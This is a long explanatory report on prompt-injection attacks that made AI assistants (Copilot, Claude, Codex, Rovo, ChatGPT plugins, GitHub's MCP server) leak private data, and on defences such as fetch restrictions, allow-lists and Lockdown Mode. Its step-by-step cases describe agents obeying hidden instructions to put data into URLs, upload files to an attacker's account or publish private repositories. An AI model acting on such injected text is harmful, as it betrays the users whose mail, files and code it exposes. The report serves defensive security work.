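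That description suits the HTML image in SearchLeak, which Microsoft could have made harmless before the browser loaded it. It suits the EchoLeak email less well, because that email contained only polite sentences that the model took as a task, with no special characters to neutralise. David C raises this objection to treating prompt injection like SQL injection. The label may lead people to expect a complete repair when Microsoft has closed only one route.

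Microsoft told Aim Labs that EchoLeak had affected no customers, according to Ravia. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft had no evidence of real attacks. Microsoft was in a good position to look for attacks because the stolen data would have passed through its own Teams service, whose records might have shown suspicious requests. Neither account explains what Microsoft searched or how far back its records went, so "no evidence of attacks" is a safer claim than "no customers affected".

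Cato, whose researchers reported ReLeak, said on publication that it knew of no affected customers or real attacks. A security company can see only its own customers' networks and what others tell it, so this is weaker evidence than a search by Microsoft would be. It does agree with the wider surveys of 2026, which found many injections on the web but few serious attempts at data theft. Microsoft's advisory says that customers don't need to do anything because it made the repairs on its servers. This is an advantage of a cloud service, since every customer gets the fix at once, including those who would never have installed an update.

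### Did the layers help?

The researchers' accounts are good evidence that the layers made attacks harder. Aim Labs first tried a simple link, which Copilot removed, and then an image, which the browser blocked. The third attempt required the victim to accept an invitation to an unfamiliar SharePoint site. Finding that SharePoint service had taken what Ravia calls tedious digging, and the team then had to search Teams for a route without such conditions. In early 2023, an attacker targeting ChatGPT had needed only one image on any server. The crude injections now circulating on the web, many copied from templates, would be unlikely to get past similar obstacles.

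How much harder several layers make an attack depends on whether the attacker can study them separately. If four layers each stop nine attempts out of ten and fail independently, an attacker who can only send complete attacks succeeds once in 10,000 attempts on average. But an attacker who can test each layer by itself needs only about ten attempts per layer on average, or forty for all four. Copilot is closer to the second case, because anyone with a subscription can send emails to their own account and see what Copilot does with them, and the browser's policy is public. Once somebody finds a gap in a fixed rule, it also works every time, in every company that uses the product.

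AI agents are making such flaws easier to find. Cato used them to find the ReLeak flaws. Antipov reports that specialists directed the agents, which wrote test cases, analysed why Copilot had refused and adjusted the next attempt. A program can also take over tedious tasks such as searching a list of 29 domains for a service that forwards requests. Microsoft can use such agents too, and has the advantage of access to the source code.

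Cato draws a harsher conclusion from its results, saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak because Copilot still could not reliably distinguish instructions from untrusted content, and each new ability created another way for data to leak. Faisal adds that Microsoft's protections against injection stopped none of the three attacks. Cato sells security for AI applications and benefits from this bleak view, but the record supports much of it. The model could not create files or run programs for an attacker until Microsoft gave Copilot those features. In May 2026, Copilot Cowork's ability to email its own user created a similar way for data to leak.

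The explanation fits two of the three ReLeak routes, but not the Bing route. That route used image loading, one of the oldest functions of a chat window, and a domain that had been on the list since at least early 2025. Microsoft had left this old permission in place after two attacks had shown how to misuse that kind of permission.

The number of published attacks is a poor measure of whether Copilot became safer over these two years, because a widely used product attracts researchers, and a team that has succeeded once will return with better tools. A better measure would be how many hours equally skilled people needed to extract data in 2025 and in 2026, but neither Microsoft nor Cato has published this.

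Old permissions need regular review by someone who knows what every listed service can do. Each new feature needs a check before release for whether it can cause any computer, at any time, to contact an address that the model has written. The file feature could, but to see this a tester would have had to keep watching Microsoft's servers for eight minutes after closing the chat.

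## Claude's web fetch tool and ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode: restricting what the assistant itself can request

A content security policy in Ana's browser doesn't cover the requests her assistant itself makes, so those need separate limits. The assistant sends them from the provider's servers when it opens a web page, or from a sandbox when it runs a program, as in one of the ReLeak attacks on Copilot.

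Zenity Labs' *Sure, Let AI Browse the Internet* suggests limiting the sites an agent can visit, having a trusted third party supply page contents from an index, or removing web browsing. Anthropic limits the addresses Claude can open. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT replaces live pages with stored copies and switches off some features.

### Which addresses Claude can open

Claude has a search tool, which returns search engine results, and a fetch tool, `web_fetch`, which retrieves the text of a single page. In September 2025 Anthropic added the fetch tool to its API, which developers use to build Claude into their own applications.

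The main safeguard is that Claude can't open an address it has composed. When Claude requests a page, ordinary program code checks whether the address came from a permitted source, such as the user's message or a search result, and refuses the request if it didn't. Suppose the stranger's email asks Claude to open a page on `pictures.example` with Ana's appointment day at the end of the address. Nobody supplied that complete address, so the request fails.

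OpenAI checks an index to see whether an address was already public. Anthropic's rule needs no crawler because it depends on how the address entered the conversation, but it allows an attacker's address that arrives through a permitted source.

Willison pointed this out when the tool appeared. The API permits any address in a user message, and developers often paste emails or documents into that message along with the user's question. It also permits addresses returned by the developer's own tools, such as a mail reader. If Ana's assistant uses the API and the stranger's email contains seven addresses, one for each day of the week, Claude could open the Tuesday address without having to compose one itself, and the stranger would learn the day of her appointment.

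In *The Memory Heist* (July 2026), the developer Ayush Paul reported a different gap in the consumer app. Claude could also open any link on a page it had already fetched, so a website's owner could present several links and learn something from each one Claude opened. Paul used this to extract his own name, employer and home town, which Claude had from earlier conversations.

Willison (2026) reports in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that Anthropic closed the gap by no longer letting the tool follow links from pages it has fetched. Anthropic paid Paul no bounty, saying it had already found the problem itself.

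The fix makes Claude worse at ordinary browsing. If Ana gives it the address of a museum's front page, it can't follow the link to the opening hours page. It can search for that page and open it from the results, but if the search doesn't return the page, Ana has to find the address and paste it in.

Anthropic's documentation for API developers, *Web fetch tool*, set out a looser rule in June 2026. The table's rule for the app comes from Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, which in November 2026 limited fetching to search results and addresses the user had shared.

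| Where the address came from | API, June 2026 | App, after the July 2026 fix |
|---|---|---|
| The user's message | Opens | Opens |
| A search result | Opens | Opens |
| A link on a page fetched earlier | Opens | Refused |
| One of the developer's own tools | Opens | Refused |
| Claude composed it | Refused | Refused |

Willison describes the fix in the app and does not mention the API. Developers who use the API can tighten the rule themselves. The `allowed_domains` setting restricts the tool to named sites, and `max_uses` limits how many pages Claude may fetch for one request, which is unlimited by default. With a limit of five, an attacker who learns one letter from each page would get only five letters.

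Willison considers `allowed_domains` the much stronger protection, as long as nobody can use the listed domains to receive data, but he calls ensuring that "a tricky proposition". Anthropic also warns developers that some risk remains, and advises them to use the tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive, but an email assistant like Ana's meets neither condition.

Both versions still permit search results as a source, so an attack like Tenable's use of Bing listings against ChatGPT might also work against Claude. The attacker would first have to get Claude's search tool to return the right pages, which is much harder than putting links on a page.

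### Codex and the network allow-list

The fetch tool can only request pages. A program that Claude or another agent runs in a sandbox can also upload files, so giving it unrestricted network access is more dangerous. But coding agents often need some network access, mainly to install software packages. A common compromise is to allow requests only to destinations on an allow-list.

OpenAI's Codex turns network access off by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, each task has two phases when Codex runs in OpenAI's cloud.

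1. Setup scripts install the software that the project needs. They can use the internet and any secrets the user has configured, such as passwords.
2. Codex removes the secrets and the agent starts work. It has no internet access unless the user has enabled it for that project's environment.

The agent therefore has neither those secrets nor an internet connection by the time it reads a stranger's bug report. Anthropic uses the same principle, and points out in an overview of its sandboxes, quoted by Willison (2026), that nobody can steal credentials from a sandbox that never contained them. The project's own code is still in the sandbox, however, so a user who turns on internet access also creates a way for that code to leak.

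Such a user can start with an empty allow-list, permit every domain, or choose a preset called "Common dependencies". The preset in OpenAI's *Agent internet access* has 71 entries, mostly sites that distribute software. OpenAI illustrates the danger with a bug report that asks Codex to run a command sending the latest code change to a public test server. That server isn't in the preset, so the request would fail if the user had chosen it.

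The preset is less reliable against an attacker who sends data to a site on the list. It includes `github.com`, `gitlab.com` and `bitbucket.org`, where anyone can open an account and store files. A further setting reduces this risk by blocking ordinary uploads and allowing only request types that normally retrieve information. It also stops the agent from doing legitimate work such as posting a comment or sending test data to a service. Data can still leave in a URL, as Superhuman's emails did when a browser requested a Google form.

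Willison called OpenAI's approach sensible, particularly because access is off by default. The version of Codex that runs on a programmer's own computer has the same default but is easier to misconfigure. One setting gives the agent's commands network access, and another, `network_proxy`, restricts that access to an allow-list. A user who turns on only the first gives the commands unrestricted network access.

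Local Codex can search the web even when its commands have no network access. By default, it reads results from an index OpenAI maintains instead of opening live pages. A misled agent therefore can't contact an attacker's site by reading a search result, although the stored text may still contain injected instructions.

### Claude Cowork and the attacker's account

Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for everyday office work, as a research preview in January 2026. Cowork runs programs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps them apart from the user's real one. The virtual machine could contact only a short list of domains, including the one for Anthropic's API.

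Two days after the release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* described a theft through that domain. A user gave Cowork access to a folder of confidential property documents and uploaded a guide, of the kind found online, to help analyse them. Hidden text in the guide made Claude upload a loan document to Anthropic's file storage, which was on the allowed domain. The upload used the attacker's API key, the credential that identifies an account, so the file arrived in the attacker's account. Cowork did not ask the user to approve anything.

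PromptArmor first demonstrated this with Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a different test, it used the same route to make Claude Opus 4.5 leak customer records, even though that model was known to resist injections better.

Rehberger found the flaw in the sandbox where Claude's chat application runs programs, and reported it to Anthropic on 25 October 2025. The default network setting was called "Package managers only", so users could reasonably have assumed that programs could use the network only to install software. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* puts the limit for one upload at 30 MB, so an attacker could take whole documents without spelling them out letter by letter.

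Anthropic closed Rehberger's report within an hour, calling it a model safety issue and therefore outside its bug bounty programme. On 30 October the company told him that such reports did qualify and that it had made a procedural mistake. The route was still open when PromptArmor tested Cowork more than two months later.

Rehberger had suggested that the sandbox allow communication only with the logged-in user's account. Anthropic's eventual fix for Cowork is similar. According to InfoQ (2026), a proxy inside the virtual machine now accepts only the token that Anthropic issued for that session, so a request with an attacker's key fails even if its destination is allowed. The proxy also blocks certain headers related to server-side fetching, the kind of function that attackers had used in Teams and Bing.

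InfoQ concludes that allowing a domain gives access to every function the domain offers. Anthropic could check the account because it runs both the sandbox and the service. The same check would be harder with an outside service such as GitHub, because the proxy would have to read encrypted requests and know which accounts belong to the user.

Some allow-lists contain simpler mistakes. Google restricted the browser used by Antigravity's agent to a list of domains. In November 2025, Willison noted that the default list included a public service that records incoming requests. An attacker could create a page there and read its log to see any data the agent sent to it.

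### Atlassian Rovo and controls that miss a tool

On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, an organisation's network settings, including any allow-list, do not apply to Cowork's web search or fetch tools. They also don't apply to Claude in Chrome, which works in the user's browser, or to tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic gives administrators separate switches for web search and Claude in Chrome. If an administrator changes the allow-list, sessions already under way keep the old one.

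When an organisation runs Claude Desktop through another company's model hosting, the allow-list does cover the fetch tool, according to Anthropic's *Web search and web fetch*. An administrator who knows the rule for one setup could easily get it wrong for another.

Atlassian, which makes the project tracker Jira and the document system Confluence, had a gap of this kind in its agent Rovo. In August 2026, PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* reported that when an organisation switched off web search for Rovo, the agent lost its search tool but kept its tool for opening web addresses. That tool would open any address, including one the model had composed.

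An attack could therefore succeed in an organisation that thought it had turned off Rovo's web access. In PromptArmor's test, a user uploaded a file with hidden instructions and asked Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo put the contents of tickets and Confluence documents into a URL on the attacker's site and opened the URL without asking for approval. When the user reopened the chat, it showed only Rovo's suggested changes to the tickets. Claude's fetch rule would have blocked the URL because Rovo had composed it.

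PromptArmor reported the problem on 23 May. Atlassian thanked the company and assigned a case number, but sent nothing further in more than two months, and Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published. Rovo also displayed images in its answers, so fixing the address tool alone would have left that route open.

Administrators can test such a control by asking the agent to open a page on a server whose logs they can read. If the request appears in the logs, the agent still has access to the web, even if the settings page shows the restriction as enabled.

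### What Lockdown Mode switches off

On 13 February 2026, OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts the features through which ChatGPT can contact outside systems. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), the company first offered it on its Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans, then began extending it on 4 June to free and paid personal accounts and to Business accounts that customers set up themselves.

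The table lists each restriction from *Lockdown Mode*, OpenAI's help page for the setting, alongside an ordinary task that restriction would affect.

| Feature | Change in Lockdown Mode | What becomes impossible or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only; search results may be old or missing | Checking whether a train is late or a shop is open today |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers or retrieve them from the web | Seeing what a plant or a piece of furniture looks like |
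| Deep Research | Off, including shopping research | Getting a long report on which washing machine to buy |
| Agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites | Off | Having ChatGPT fill in a booking form |
| Canvas, a workspace for text and code | Users cannot give its programs network access | Building a small page that shows live exchange rates |
| File downloads | ChatGPT cannot download files to analyse | Analysing a public spreadsheet without first downloading it by hand |
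| Connected apps on personal and self-managed Business accounts | No live access or changes where these conflict with the protections | Finding a message that arrived this morning, or adding an event to a calendar |

Users can still upload files and images and generate pictures in Lockdown Mode. The mode does not change ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, the sharing of conversations, or whether OpenAI may use them for training. Turning on Lockdown Mode disables Developer Mode, and vice versa, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*.

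Lockdown Mode's browsing restriction also prevents leaks through the model's choice of page, which OpenAI's ordinary address check does not. ChatGPT reads a copy of the page from OpenAI's storage, so the website's owner sees no visit and can't learn even the answer to a yes-or-no question from which page the model chose.

Injected instructions can still reach the model through a stored page or an uploaded file. If Ana saved the day's messages and uploaded them for a summary, the stranger's hidden text could make the summary wrong.

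### Connected apps and exceptions

Lockdown Mode works differently in workspaces that an organisation manages. An administrator creates a role with Lockdown Mode and assigns people to it. The mode does not automatically disable every connected app, because some of their work may depend on those apps, so the administrator has to choose which apps and actions remain available.

OpenAI's guidance sorts these actions by risk and has no low-risk category. It recommends against two kinds:

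- any action by an app that the organisation does not trust, even one that only reads data;
- changes made through a trusted app if an attacker might be able to see the result.

For example, if ChatGPT comments on a public project, it contacts only a trusted service, but the stranger who planted the instructions can read the comment like anyone else.

The medium-risk category covers reading from a trusted app and making changes that only trusted people can see, such as an edit to a private team document. Reading from an app sends nothing to an attacker directly, but it can supply private data that an attacker then steals through another action. OpenAI treats sources that an administrator has indexed in advance the same way. They reduce live requests but still contain sensitive information.

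This guidance is more useful than a list of trusted apps because it covers who will see the result of each action. It is also demanding, because administrators have to know how every app displays and shares what ChatGPT writes. If they get this wrong, people in the role may lose live browsing and Deep Research while data can still leave through an app.

People with personal or self-managed Business accounts can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat by selecting its label next to the message box. Ana could do this to ask about today's trains and keep the mode on in her other chats. But ChatGPT's memory stays on unless she disables it separately, so the unprotected chat may contain facts from her protected ones. Turning the mode off this way is safest when ChatGPT has no private memories to use.

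Lockdown Mode does not affect network access in Codex. Codex commands have no network access by default, but if a user has turned it on, it stays on after they enable Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT. OpenAI marks that Codex setting and some other network features with an "Elevated Risk" label, which was introduced together with Lockdown Mode and describes the danger without blocking anything.

OpenAI does not guarantee that Lockdown Mode prevents all data theft. It expects some risk to remain from enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features, and techniques nobody has discovered yet. The SearchLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot is some evidence for the risk from unforeseen combinations, because it needed three separate faults.

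### Who should accept the trade

Lockdown Mode makes little difference to people who mainly use ChatGPT to edit text, discuss uploaded contracts or ask about facts that rarely change. People who use ChatGPT to follow the news, compare prices or manage a calendar would lose much of what they want from it. An outdated answer can also be worse than no answer, for example if a user asks whether a medicine has been recalled and does not realise that the answer comes from an old copy of a page.

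In February OpenAI said Lockdown Mode was for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and that most users did not need it. By June the company was also recommending it to people with personal accounts when they work with sensitive information. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, said the trade-off was worthwhile for people at higher risk because of who they are, what they work on or what data they handle. The Next Web went further and recommended the mode to anyone who handles sensitive data in ChatGPT.

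That recommendation seems too broad. Many people connect sensitive data to an assistant so it can act for them, which it cannot do without being able to read new mail or change a calendar. For a journalist protecting a source or a lawyer reviewing uploaded evidence, live connections matter less and a leak could do far more harm.

Willison had criticised OpenAI's first address check as half-baked, but in *OpenAI Help* (Willison, 2026) he wrote that this measure "looks really good to me". He approved of blocking the routes by which data leaves, and especially of using fixed rules instead of another AI system that an attacker might also mislead.

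He also concluded that if some users need Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT's default settings do not provide robust protection against a determined attacker.

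## ChatGPT plugins in 2023: user consent and the user's identity

Lockdown Mode limits connected apps because a misled model can use them to read or change things in the user's accounts. ChatGPT first had this problem in 2023, when OpenAI added plugins that connected it to other companies' services. A plugin could search for flights, read a user's mail or edit a programming project. Two months after the launch, Johann Rehberger showed that text fetched through one plugin could make ChatGPT misuse another. OpenAI and the plugin developers then had to decide when to ask the user before a plugin acted, and whose permissions the plugin should have.

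### How a plugin worked

OpenAI announced plugins on 23 March 2023 with twelve outside companies, including Expedia, Slack and Zapier. According to its launch post, *ChatGPT Plugins*, each developer wrote a manifest, a short file with one description of the plugin for people and another for the model. The manifest also listed any login method and linked to a specification of the requests the service accepted.

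Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023), in *LLM Platform Security*, describe what happened when somebody used a plugin.

1. The user enabled the plugin and, if it needed an account, logged in to the service. Plugins that acted on an account typically used OAuth, a standard that lets software use an account without knowing the password.
2. ChatGPT added the plugin's description and its list of possible requests to the text for the model.
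3. The user asked a question. The model chose a plugin by its description and wrote a request.
4. ChatGPT sent the request to the plugin's server and gave the model the result, as with any tool. The model then wrote an answer or called another plugin.

All the plugins a user had enabled shared one conversation, so ChatGPT could combine them, for example by finding a flight with one and a hotel with another. Any plugin's text could also affect the whole conversation. Iqbal and colleagues found that AMZPRO, a plugin for writing Amazon product descriptions, included an instruction to always reply in English. When AMZPRO was enabled but not in use, ChatGPT replied in English to a question asked in Urdu.

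Before the launch, OpenAI's testers had found that plugins released without safeguards could inject prompts and send fraudulent emails. OpenAI therefore limited its own browsing plugin to fetching pages, so it could not submit forms. The company wrote that this reduced some risks without eliminating them.

### One web page and two plugins

Rehberger first noticed the problem with the Expedia plugin. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* describes how he had ChatGPT open a web page whose text made it search for flights through the plugin, though the user had not asked for flights. The search wasted only a little time and computation, so he looked for a plugin that could do more damage.

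He chose Zapier, an automation service that connects to many other applications. With the user's permission, the Zapier plugin let ChatGPT read Gmail, Google Drive and Slack. In the demonstration he published on 19 May 2023, the user asked ChatGPT to open a web page with a different plugin, WebPilot. Instructions on the page made the model fetch the user's latest email through Zapier, summarise it and add the summary to a web address. The model then used WebPilot to open that address, which sent the summary to the attacker's server.

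Willison (2023), in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, called this the first working demonstration he had seen of private data leaking through ChatGPT plugins. WebPilot opened the pages it was asked to open, and Zapier read mail with the user's permission, so the attack did not depend on a malicious plugin. As with Bing Chat, the attacker didn't need to own the page.

On the same day, in a post quoted by Thacker (2023), Rehberger asked OpenAI why no human had to approve the step. ChatGPT's output sometimes included a request for confirmation, but only when the model happened to write one, and Rehberger's page included an instruction not to.

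### The confused deputy and cross-site request forgery

ChatGPT was a confused deputy in this attack because it was acting for the web page's author when it used its permission to read the user's mail. Zapier could check that the request came with the user's permission, but not whether the user or a stranger had caused it.

Websites have long had a similar problem called cross-site request forgery (CSRF). A hostile page can make a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. The browser automatically attaches the visitor's login cookie, so the other site may accept the request as genuine. Rehberger gave the example of a page that changes the firewall settings on a visitor's home router. He called the ChatGPT version cross-plugin request forgery.

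The usual web defence doesn't transfer easily to ChatGPT. A website can put a secret code in its own forms and refuse any request without it. This works because the browser prevents a page on one site from reading a page on another. ChatGPT had no such barrier between the user's question, the web page and the email. They were all in the same text, so a model following the attacker's instructions could have used a secret code placed there.

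The plugin attack was also worse than ordinary CSRF because it could expose data. In ordinary CSRF, the attacker can usually change something but can't read the reply, because the browser withholds it from the hostile page. ChatGPT put the reply into the model's text, and the model could send it out through another plugin. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* therefore warns that even plugins that only read data need protection.

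### Zapier's confirmation and OpenAI's rule

Zapier responded quickly by requiring the user to confirm, and it made sure that the confirmation came from the logged-in user, which Rehberger considered essential. If clicking a link in the chat had been enough, an attacker could have told ChatGPT to open it. Zapier's confirmation worked more like the secret code in a web form, because it relied on something the injected text could not supply.

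OpenAI then added a rule to reject plugins that did not enforce user confirmation before taking an action. A post in *This plugin's service doesn't align with ChatGPT's accepted use cases*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, lists this rule with Zapier as the example to follow. It also lists a requirement to use OAuth for any plugin that "takes actions in the world".

Iqbal and colleagues describe the confirmation rule as applying to requests that might alter the user's data. Reading an email or opening a web page doesn't alter that data. On that interpretation, the rule would have allowed every step of Rehberger's email theft without confirmation, and Zapier had gone further than the rule required.

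OpenAI also enforced the rule poorly. For Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, Rehberger downloaded the details of 445 approved plugins and found that 51 used OAuth, so they could probably act on a user's account. He tested a few of these and found more that an attacker could misuse through a web page. One, Chat with Code, gave ChatGPT access to the user's GitHub projects, and his test page made ChatGPT switch private projects to public.

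OpenAI removed Chat with Code after a different incident, because the plugin did not ask users to confirm its actions. A Reddit user had reported that ChatGPT posted an issue (an entry in a project's list of bugs and tasks) on GitHub, apparently by accident. OpenAI removed the plugin a few hours after the story reached the front page of Hacker News, a popular forum for programmers.

Other plugins stayed available. Rehberger had written to OpenAI about such problems at least four times with little result, and some developers did not answer his emails. In *New Important Instructions*, a conference talk that December, Rehberger (2023) said many plugins in the store were still vulnerable. Zapier is the only plugin his posts credit with adding confirmation.

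Rehberger wanted OpenAI to build the protection into ChatGPT, so that it wouldn't depend on hundreds of developers. By default, one plugin would not be able to trigger another. ChatGPT would show which plugin it was about to call and what data it would send, and might let the user edit that data first. This would have covered reading data as well as writing it, but users would have had to answer many more questions.

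### The wider study of 268 plugins

Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner examined the plugin store between 6 June and 31 July 2023. They listed ways in which plugins, users and ChatGPT could harm one another. They then downloaded the manifests and specifications of 268 plugins, plus a few later ones, and read them for signs of these risks. When a plugin looked risky, they installed it and tried the relevant function in ChatGPT.

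The table gives some of their counts, with an example of each risk.

| Risk | Plugins | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting private data | 35 | PDF Exporter received a user's login details because they were in the conversation it converted |
| Taking over an account on another service | 27 | Two developers offered identical plugins called Upskillr, so a user could have trusted the wrong one |
| Attracting every request on a topic | 14 | Expedia's description told the model to use it for all travel questions |
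| Taking requests meant for another plugin | 12 | Lexi Shopper mentioned Amazon in its description and received requests meant for no outside service |
| Changing how ChatGPT behaves | 6 | AMZPRO made it reply in English |
| Taking over a user's computer | 2 | ChatSSHPlug asked for passwords or private keys to the user's server |

These figures count plugins capable of risky behaviour, not attacks. The researchers point out that bugs or careless design could explain what they saw. They also could not inspect the programs on the developers' servers, so they may have missed some risks.

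OpenAI thanked them but decided that the issues posed no security risk to its platform. That may have been true of OpenAI's own systems, but most of the risks in the table fall on users.

Iqbal and colleagues recommended permissions like those on a phone, where an app must get approval before it can use the camera or contacts. They also recommended running each plugin in isolation, with defined rules for passing information between plugins. Isolation would have kept AMZPRO's instruction away from unrelated questions. But a user who wants one plugin to use another's results has to let some text pass between them, and that text may contain an injection.

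### The advice of 2023

Security researchers recommended restricting what an application displays, asking the user before sensitive actions, and limiting what a plugin can do with the user's identity. No single document described all three measures in detail.

The advice on rendering came mainly from Rehberger, who had studied leaks through images and links. His December talk recommended a content security policy. NVIDIA's security team published two guides that year, but the company gave detailed advice on images and links only in a later post, which credits Rehberger's work.

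Embrace The Red advised human review for risky uses in April 2023, before the plugin demonstrations. In November, NVIDIA's *Best Practices for Securing LLM-Enabled Applications* advised developers to ask for the user's consent again, with a summary of the planned action, whenever a plugin operated on a sensitive system. It also recommended asking when several plugins ran in sequence, as in the email theft.

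OWASP, an organisation known for its lists of common security flaws, gave similar advice in its first Top 10 for applications built on language models. The entry on insecure plugin design, *LLM07*, calls for manual approval of any action by a sensitive plugin. It also warns against treating everything the model writes as if the user had written it.

Thacker (2023), in *PIPE*, the "Prompt Injection Primer for Engineers", advises that the user and the AI feature should share a login session or token, so that the feature can't retrieve data the user isn't allowed to see. None of these guides recommends that a plugin never carry the user's identity. The primer also recommends read-only access where possible, but its list of defences doesn't include asking the user or restricting images.

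OWASP's *LLM08*, the entry on excessive agency, is consistent with Thacker's position on identity. It recommends that a tool act in the context of the specific user, with only the permissions the task needs. NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection*, from August 2023, came closest to the stricter rule, advising that plugins requiring authorization should generally not run after any other plugin.

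### What a plugin can reach with different identities

Suppose Ana wants a plugin to help with her mail. The developer could give it access in several ways.

| The plugin's access | What a misled model could reach | What Ana gives up |
|---|---|---|
| No login | Public information | Help with her mail, and bookings in her name |
| A shared account that can open every customer's mailbox | Other customers' mail as well as hers | No features, but much of her privacy |
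| Ana's own login, limited to reading | Her mail | Sending and deleting through the plugin |
| Ana's own login with full access | Her mail, and the ability to send or delete it | No features |

A plugin without a login can't open Ana's mailbox, so an attacker has much less to steal. OpenAI also limited what such plugins could learn about users over time by sending them an identifier that lasted no longer than one day or one chat. But the plugin can still receive private data from the conversation, as PDF Exporter did. It can also send out data that another plugin has fetched. For example, WebPilot opened a web address containing a summary of Ana's mail without needing access to her mailbox.

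Replacing the user's login with a shared service account can make prompt injection more damaging. OWASP gives the example of a plugin that should read one user's documents but connects with an account that can read everyone's. The document store then can't restrict each user to their own documents, because all requests come from the same account. If the model decides whose documents to fetch, an injected instruction can make it fetch someone else's. NVIDIA warns that an attacker can impersonate other users if the application relies on the prompt to identify the user. A shared account is safe enough if it can only read public data, such as a shop's product list.

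A limited login is usually the best choice for a plugin that has to work with private data. In OWASP's example, an email assistant only summarises messages, so the developer should choose a plugin that can't send mail, and the user's login should permit only reading. Then neither the model nor an attacker could send spam from the user's address.

However, a read-only login would not have prevented the May 2023 theft, because Zapier only had to read an email. In its August guide, NVIDIA recommends a stricter rule, which is to make each request with the lowest privileges of anyone whose text has reached the model in the current interaction. Under that rule, Zapier would have refused the request, because the web page's author had contributed text and had no right to read the user's mail. NVIDIA's advice on the order of plugins would also have stopped the attack, since Zapier ran after WebPilot.

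These rules would make an assistant much less useful. Ana could not have ChatGPT look up a restaurant's opening hours and then add dinner to her calendar. Under the lowest-privilege rule, one message from a stranger would also stop the assistant from checking her calendar before drafting a reply.

Neither rule would help if the attack began in her inbox. The mail plugin would run first, with her permission, and the model would read the stranger's message. The model could then use a browsing plugin to open an address ending in "tuesday". The browsing plugin needs no login, and anyone, including the stranger, can request a public page. Limiting privileges controls what a request can reach, but not what private data the model puts in it, so the application still has to restrict which addresses the plugin can open.

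Developers can also restrict what a plugin can do. NVIDIA suggests letting an email-forwarding plugin accept only recipients in the user's address book. Ana could then forward a message to a colleague without being asked to confirm, and the stranger could not receive it unless she had already saved his address. She would have to write to new contacts herself.

### What replaced plugins

OpenAI stopped new plugin conversations on 19 March 2024 and ended existing ones on 9 April, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*. It replaced plugins with GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT that can call outside services through "Actions". Iqbal and colleagues note that Actions have a similar structure to plugins, so the change did not remove the confused deputy problem. Zapier now directs former users of its plugin to an MCP server that offers more than 40,000 actions in 9,000 applications.

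OpenAI revived the word "plugin" in March 2026, at first only in Codex, according to its changelog. The new plugins can contain MCP tools, written instructions called skills, or both. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* forbid several practices that Iqbal and colleagues found in 2023. Developers may not write descriptions that steer the model towards their own plugin, as Expedia did, or collect passwords and keys, as ChatSSHPlug did.

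The guidelines also forbid developers from instructing the model to call another plugin. This rule doesn't stop cross-plugin attacks like Rehberger's, in which the instructions came from a web page and both plugins' developers were honest.

Developers must also label each tool to show whether it only reads data, can do irreversible damage, or deals with public or open-ended destinations. OpenAI states that the labels do not replace permission checks or human confirmation of irreversible operations. Under its definitions, a tool that reads Gmail and a tool that opens web pages would both count as read-only, so an application that looked at each tool separately could easily miss the danger of combining them. It could instead ask the user before the model contacts an open-ended destination after reading private data.

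OWASP no longer has a separate entry for plugins. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* covers "extensions", a term that includes tools, skills and plugins. The entry gives three causes of harm: too many functions, too many permissions, and too much freedom to act without approval. Excessive agency rose to third place in 2026, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

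The 2026 ranking also drew on thousands of real incidents. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says excessive agency is the risk where the incident data and expert opinion agree most clearly. Zenity sells protection for AI agents, so it benefits from attention to this risk.

OWASP's first list recommended human approval for all actions, whereas the 2025 edition recommends it only for "high-impact actions". This spares users many interruptions, but developers now have to decide which actions count as high-impact, and many would probably not include reading a single email.

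## GitHub's tool server for AI agents: limiting whose permissions are used

MCP servers now do much of what ChatGPT plugins did in 2023, and a misled model can misuse the user's permissions through them in the same way. In April 2025, GitHub released an MCP server that lets an agent read code, go through bug reports and propose changes under the user's own account. A year later, Morrow (2026), the engineer who leads its development, said in *Scaling GitHub for your Agents* that it handled about seven million tool calls a week.

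### A public issue and a private salary

GitHub keeps each project in a repository, which can be public or private. Anyone with an account can usually open an issue on a public repository, and the security company Invariant Labs used this in a demonstration on 26 May 2025. Its *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes the following sequence.

1. The attacker opens an issue on the user's public repository, with instructions for an AI agent in its text.
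2. The user asks Claude Desktop, which is connected to GitHub's MCP server, to look at the open issues there.
3. The model reads the issue, follows the instructions and reads the user's private repositories.
4. It opens a pull request on the public repository that contains what it found.

That public pull request revealed the names of private projects on the test account, the account owner's plan to move to South America, and a salary. The model was Claude 4 Opus, Anthropic's newest at the time. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs points out that many people choose "Always Allow" and stop watching the calls.

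GitHub had no reason to refuse any of these requests, because the access token belonged to the user, who was entitled to read the issues, read the private repositories and propose changes to the public one. The attack did not exploit a bug in the server. The agent could reach private information because the server works through the user's account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server alone.

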